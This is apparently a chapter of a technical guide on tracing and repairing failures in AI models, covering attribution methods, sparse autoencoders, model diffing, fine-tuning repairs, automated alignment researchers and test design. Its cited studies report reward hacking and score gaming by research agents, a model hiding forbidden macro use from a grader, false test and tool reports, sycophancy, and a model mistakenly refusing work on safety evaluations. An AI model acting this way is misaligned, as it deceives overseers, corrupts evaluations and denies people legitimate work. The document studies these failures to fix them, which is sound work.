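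Different attribution methods may also characterize the data's influence differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any single type of method may be incomplete, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports their claim. Some researchers now follow attribution with an intervention, as Goodfire did. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares the effects of deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same influential examples, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) changes training data to see how it affects the formation of a model's internal circuits. Attribution is also harder in RL because the policy generates its own training data, in the form of rollouts, during training. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) extends attribution to these rollouts, but developers can only trace the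 ones they saved.

### Looking inside the model

An engineer can also look for the internal activity behind an output. At every token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks these down into features, which OpenAI says humans can often interpret. One feature might be active on text about Russia, another on text about deception.

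The features that are most active during a failure need not have caused it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used a score that also takes account of a feature's effect on the output:

attribution = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *a* is the activation at a token in the prompt, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, *d* is the feature's direction, and *g* is the gradient of the loss on the output under study. The first factor measures how strongly the feature pushes the model toward that output, and the second measures how far the feature is above its usual level, so a feature scores high only when it has both.

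Researchers at OpenAI studied two models with known faults. One had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. For each prompt, they subtracted the good answer's attribution from the bad answer's, then averaged the differences over 35 pairs of answers for the first model and 148 for the second.

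Their SAE had about two million features, and measuring the effects directly would have required a separate run of the model for each feature. The formula makes the search practical by assuming that the effect grows linearly, which can be badly wrong. They therefore checked the top 100 features by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction as the model generates text, and had GPT-5 grade the results. Suppressing many of the features made the faulty models behave better. The formula's list contained more features with a real effect than a list based only on differences in activity between the faulty model and a normal one.

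The same feature ranked first in both studies. Amplifying it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It was most active on heated political writing, and steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory text. This illustrates a weakness of steering toward a failure, since strong enough steering may produce bad behavior through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Suppressing the feature in the faulty model is the better test of whether it causes the failure.

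*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares scores read from activations with estimates of what happens when a feature is absent. Where the two agreed on direction, the scores overstated the effect by a median factor of about 7.5 to 11. They also missed features that acted only at tokens before the one used for the score.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found a failure similar to the false test report. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Claude reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected an intentional lie. They computed an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the output. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that answer outweighed the tool's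 result when it wrote the report. The deception features became active after Claude had given the answer, which suggests that it detected the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Training against an intent to deceive might not have fixed the problem. However, each graph explains only one output, and other false reports could have other causes.

Another tool describes activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and a second, shortened copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. Descriptions received a higher reward when the reconstruction was more accurate.

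The tool helped Anthropic explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the tool's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They guessed that the fine-tuning data contained prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language, then found such examples. This supports their explanation, but retraining without the examples would be a stronger test.

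The method requires training two large networks for each model studied. The descriptions also contain many false details, including references to text that was never in the prompt. The researchers therefore rely more on general themes that recur over several tokens than on specific claims.

### Comparing versions and reading transcripts

When a new version of a model fails in a way the old one didn't, engineers can compare the two versions' internal activity, a method called model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens this to reviewing changes in software and notes that it can reveal tendencies nobody thought to test for. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used it to find "misaligned persona" features in models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent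 misalignment*, examined features that became less active after training on bad advice and found several with a causal link to good behavior.

These studies compared models before and after a narrow fine-tuning run. An ordinary release combines many changes, so most of the differences will be unrelated to the failure. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect differences in activity to be an even poorer guide to causes for such releases.

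A simpler approach gives both versions of the model the same prompts and asks a language model to describe how their outputs differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) found that an improved version of this approach performed about as well as an SAE method and usually found more abstract differences. It is also affordable, since reading 10,000 session logs of 20,000 tokens each would cost $400 at $2 per million tokens.

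A model that reads transcripts can group failures and suggest where they concentrate, but the engineer still has to test its suggestions by removing the suspected cause and checking whether the failures decrease. The model may also generalize from a few striking cases. To check for this, the engineer can have it look for the pattern in new transcripts with the version labels hidden, then compare the counts between versions.

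A model that reviews transcripts may also favor models from its own family. Anthropic asked Claude models to score the safety of transcripts and told them that either Claude or another company's model had written each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored transcripts labeled as Claude's measurably more leniently. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

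### Asking the model why

Asking a model why it did something is easy, but its explanation is another output of the same network and may leave out what influenced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed this by giving Opus 4.6 a version of the odd-number test described earlier. The model always gave an odd number unless the test included a clue that even numbers would earn a reward, in which case it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

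The researchers then changed the model's activations at one token to represent a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward. The model gave odd numbers much more often, which is good evidence that the unmentioned reward had affected its choice. The researchers describe the model's behavior on this prompt as brittle, so we can't infer from this result how often such omissions happen in ordinary use.

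In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a stored sequence of commands) despite instructions not to, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it was reasoning about how to mislead a grader, though nothing it wrote revealed this reasoning.

A model's stated reasons can also be sincere. Opus 4.6 once refused to help make safety tests more realistic, partly because, it said, this would undermine safety evaluations. The researchers wanted to improve the tests by making them harder to recognize, so they wondered whether the model had made up its reason. But features for harmful and deceptive requests were already active while the model read the prompt, and the researchers found no separate sign of concealment when it explained its refusal. The model appears to have mistaken the request for a harmful one, though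 its explanation alone could not have shown this.

If the coding assistant says it reported 42 passing tests because the test command timed out, the engineer can search the log for a timeout and rerun the task with a faster test suite. In the invented session, the log contains no test command, so this explanation would be false too.

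## Repairing a failure and checking the repair

Once a developer has confirmed the cause of a failure, they can usually repair it in several ways. The fast repairs leave the model's parameters unchanged or restore an older set, and the slow ones retrain the model.

### Kinds of repair

The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Hours | Only products that use that prompt | May distort other answers |
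| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day | Everything the update changed | Loses the update's improvements and brings back older faults |
| Targeted fine-tuning | Hours to days | The failure and perhaps similar ones | Over-refusal and loss of other abilities |
| Filter the training data | A training run | The retrained model and later ones | Removes some useful examples too |
| Remove or reweight a reward | A training run | All behavior the reward shaped | Weakens whatever the reward was meant to encourage |
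| Add new training environments | Weeks or more | Potentially a whole class of tasks | New loopholes for the policy to exploit |

A quick patch is right when the failure is harming people now and the developer can easily undo the patch. For example, when GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI changed its prompt and rolled back the model, and neither step required knowing which training signal was at fault.

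Changing the prompt leaves the tendency in the model, so the failure can return in any product that uses a different prompt. The tendency can also spread to the next model if that model is trained on this one's outputs, as happened with the goblin metaphors. Removing a faulty reward stops future training from reinforcing the tendency, but a model that already has it keeps it until further training removes it.

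For the invented coding assistant, the developer could add an instruction to the system prompt to report only test results that appear in the log. A more reliable patch would have the interface print the actual test output, or "no tests run", beside the closing message. The assistant might still write that "all 42 tests pass", but the programmer would see the contradiction. Neither patch would stop the assistant from making other false claims, such as one about a security scan.

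### From one bad example to a repaired model

Targeted fine-tuning often starts from a single bad output, but a model trained on one example may learn only to avoid that wording. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that turns one example into a broader repair.

The agent first describes how the prompt might have caused the failure. This hypothesis defines a category of prompts that should cause it again. Each later hypothesis changes an earlier one in at most two ways, such as by changing the topic. For every hypothesis, Anthropic's Bloom tool writes 20 harmful prompts, and the agent replaces the harmful part of each to make a benign counterpart. Before proposing more hypotheses, the agent checks how often the model failed on the earlier harmful prompts and how often it was too defensive on the benign ones. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses produce roughly 1,100 prompts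 of each kind.

For sycophancy, the harmful prompts are conversations in which a user rejects a correct answer. In the benign ones, the model's first answer was wrong and the user corrects it. Without the benign prompts, a model could get a perfect score by never changing its answer.

The agent uses about 70% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 10% for a final test. Training and validation prompts come from the same hypotheses, and test prompts come from different ones. The agent fine-tunes a low-rank adapter, a small set of added parameters, and leaves the original parameters fixed. To keep the model from forgetting other skills, the agent adds ordinary requests to the training data, paired with the answers the model gave before the repair. After each run, the agent reads the results and adjusts the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the mix of data. Zhang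 and colleagues let it do this 30 times per failure. They wanted a failure rate below 5%, a loss of at most 1% on tests of ability, and as few overly defensive answers as possible.

Most tests of the agent used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. On the final test for sycophancy, the repaired model failed on 5.3% of the harmful prompts, just above the target. It was too defensive on only 1.1% of the benign prompts, but with about 110 prompts (a tenth of 1,100), that is a single response if each ran once.

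On a sycophancy benchmark built by other researchers, the model's score fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests differ too much to compare 5.3% and 42% directly, but a developer who had seen only the agent's own test would probably have thought the failure was nearly gone. Scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning, changed by no more than their margins of error.

Zhang and colleagues also tried putting 20 examples in the prompt instead of changing the model's parameters. With this repair, the model failed on 35% of the harmful test prompts, compared with 5.3% after fine-tuning, and was too defensive on 2.3% of the benign ones.

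Simpler fine-tuning recipes did worse too. One generated ten times as many jailbreak prompts as it needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst responses, and trained the model on corrected versions of those responses. The failure rate was still 12.7% on the final test and 19% on the validation set. Fine-tuning on sycophancy data from an earlier paper made sycophancy worse.

A repair can badly damage a model, as a trial on Llama-3.1-8B showed. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on a random mix of the data with the settings they had used for Qwen, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%. Most questions on that test have ten options, so 12% is close to guessing. The agent avoided this drop by choosing new settings and using 85% of the training budget for ordinary data. That left little for the repair, and the sycophancy failure rate fell by only just over two percentage points. The researchers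 recommend adding repair data to a model's general post-training instead of fine-tuning a finished model.

### Automated researchers

The A3 agent varies the data and settings of a fixed method. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents also invented the method. For each of ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the research literature, proposed training methods, tried them on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and shared the results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training time on one GPU. The agents could not use benchmark data or train the models to imitate a stronger one, and a monitoring model checked their code before it ran.

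Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. If 1 is a perfect score, the share of the safety gap that a method closes on one benchmark is

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0%, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

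The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and reduced the failures in nearly all of the Petri audits.

Using several benchmarks was essential. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

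The full report supports a weaker claim than Anthropic's summary, which says the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. The check rejected a method only if the score on one of three ability tests fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on the instruction-following test fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop could be due to chance, but if the methods had no effect on instruction following and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The results are not fully independent, because the researchers reused test prompts and some models, but a real loss still seems likely.

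Over-refusal was another easy way for a model to look safer. In a separate week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents tried to reduce ten failures at once. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6, while one that the over-refusal check rejected scored 48.0. Without that check, the developer would have chosen a model that looked much safer partly because it refused too many requests.

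Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method did better on all seven failures that these ideas covered. On deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 85% for the agents' best methods. The best human proposal came much closer, with Anthropic putting the agents' best method 20% ahead of it. The central idea of both was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it.

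The researchers acknowledge that this was not a direct contest. The agents saw their scores and revised their methods, while the people submitted a plan and never saw a result. The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upward. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero, and a few rounds of tuning might have changed that. The study shows that agents can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the human researchers, but not that they have better ideas.

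Another trial came closer to a real repair. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had used that audit to choose its solution, so the comparison probably overstates how well the repair worked.

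Chen and colleagues list other limits. Their method works only on failures that someone can already measure, so it can't help with failures that are unknown or too rare to have a benchmark. They tested only three kinds of ability. They also did not check whether the repairs would survive extensive RL on other tasks, which matters to any developer who repairs a model partway through training.

### When the agents game the score

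The monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, but in none of the methods that the researchers selected. In 26 of these attempts, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. One reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), had already run into this problem. Published in April, it gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a research question called weak-to-strong supervision, which asks how well a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher. The measure was

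gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Two researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat comparisons. The agents recovered 97% after five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on code, but their second-best made results on code worse. Anthropic then used its production training system to try one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 and found no significant improvement. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, suspect that the agents' ideas exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

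Some agents ignored the teacher. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it. On code, where the task was to predict whether a program was correct, another agent ran the program against tests and used the result. Agents also tried different random seeds and kept whichever happened to score best. Limiting the number of submissions didn't help unless the limit was as low as about ten for hundreds of hours of work, because the agents budgeted their attempts. The researchers disqualified the hacks they detected. They conclude that the hard part of such research is shifting from proposing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

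### Training broader traits

All of these methods begin with a known failure. OpenAI has instead tested training general good conduct to see how many failures it reduces. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 fields, including medicine, law and engineering, and wrote criteria for a good response. The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary RL data mix with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained for the same amount on the ordinary mix alone.

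The new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The model also did better on an evaluation of deceptive tool use, although the added data did not specifically train honesty about tools. This is the reported result closest to the coding assistant's false test report.

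Two controls make the result more convincing. In the first, the added conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The second kept the conversations from all 12 fields but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore seem to have come from the reward rather than the choice of conversations.

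The improvement was smaller on realistic inputs. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used data from real ChatGPT traffic, but its average gain across all 16 was only 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 evaluations must then have been about 11.5 points. The smaller figure may be the better guide to what users would notice. The gap doesn't prove that the model was responding to signs of a test, because the two groups of evaluations measure different behavior.

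The model's refusal rate also rose, from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations. Refusals don't account for all of the improvement, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on prompts that neither had refused. They found no loss on tests of science, mathematics, coding or instruction following.

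They also fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice, to see whether its good behavior would last. On three evaluations unrelated to health, its scores fell by 0.26 less on average than those of a comparison model. But the comparison model had not been through RL, so ordinary RL might have provided the same protection.

Broad training could reduce failures that nobody has found yet, which targeted repairs can do only by luck. But broad training doesn't guarantee that any particular failure is fixed, so developers still have to test for the ones they know about.

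### Testing a repair

A lower failure rate on the prompts used for the repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the model may have learned only those prompts or learned to refuse requests in general. Four further checks cover the likely ways this result could be misleading.

| Check | For the coding assistant | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts | New projects, slow test suites, and claims about builds or security scans | The repair covers only the original situation |
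| Benign counterparts | Sessions in which the tests ran and passed | The assistant no longer reports true results plainly |
| Unrelated abilities | Ordinary programming and writing tasks | The repair damaged other skills |
| An independent grader | A script that compares each claim with the log, and people who read a sample | The model learned to satisfy the grader used in the repair |

The developer should also count how often the assistant runs the tests, because it could stop lying by always writing "I have not run the tests" and still ignore the programmer's request.

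Each check needs enough prompts to detect the change that matters. To compare failure rates *p₁* and *p₂*, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of prompts per model is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

For rates of 5% and 3%, this gives 7.84 × 0.0766 / 0.0004, or about 1,500.

| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per model |
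|---|---|
| 68% and 42% | 54 |
| 5% and 3% | 1,500 |
| 1.5% and 2.7% | 2,200 |
| 0.5% and 0.3% | 15,600 |

The rates in the first row match A3's result on the independent sycophancy benchmark, and those in the third match the increase in everyday refusals after trait training. Detecting a small side effect can therefore take far more prompts than detecting a large improvement. With only 200 prompts per model, a developer would detect a real drop from 5% to 3% about one time in six. The formula assumes an accurate grader and independent prompts, so 1,500 slight rewordings of one request would not be enough. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing their results prompt by prompt can reduce the number needed.

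### Keeping the case as a regression test

After a successful repair, the developer should keep the original case and variations of it as regression tests for every later model. Running the case once is rarely enough. If the failure occurs in 5% of runs, the developer needs about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The test becomes less informative each time the developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose 20 attempted repairs all leave the true failure rate at 5%, and the developer tests each on 200 prompts. There is about a 70% chance that at least one will show a failure rate of 2.5% or less, and the developer may release it as a success. The August agents that resubmitted unchanged models were exploiting this kind of luck. Retesting the selected model on prompts not used to choose it removes the error.

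Training on the test cases does more lasting damage, because the model can then pass them and still have the tendency they were written to detect. Developers should keep the cases out of the training data, including any data that models generate from them, and keep a second set only for final release decisions. They should also write new versions of the cases as the product changes. For example, a test for false claims about a test command will not catch an assistant that has since gained a browser and claims to have checked a web page it never opened.
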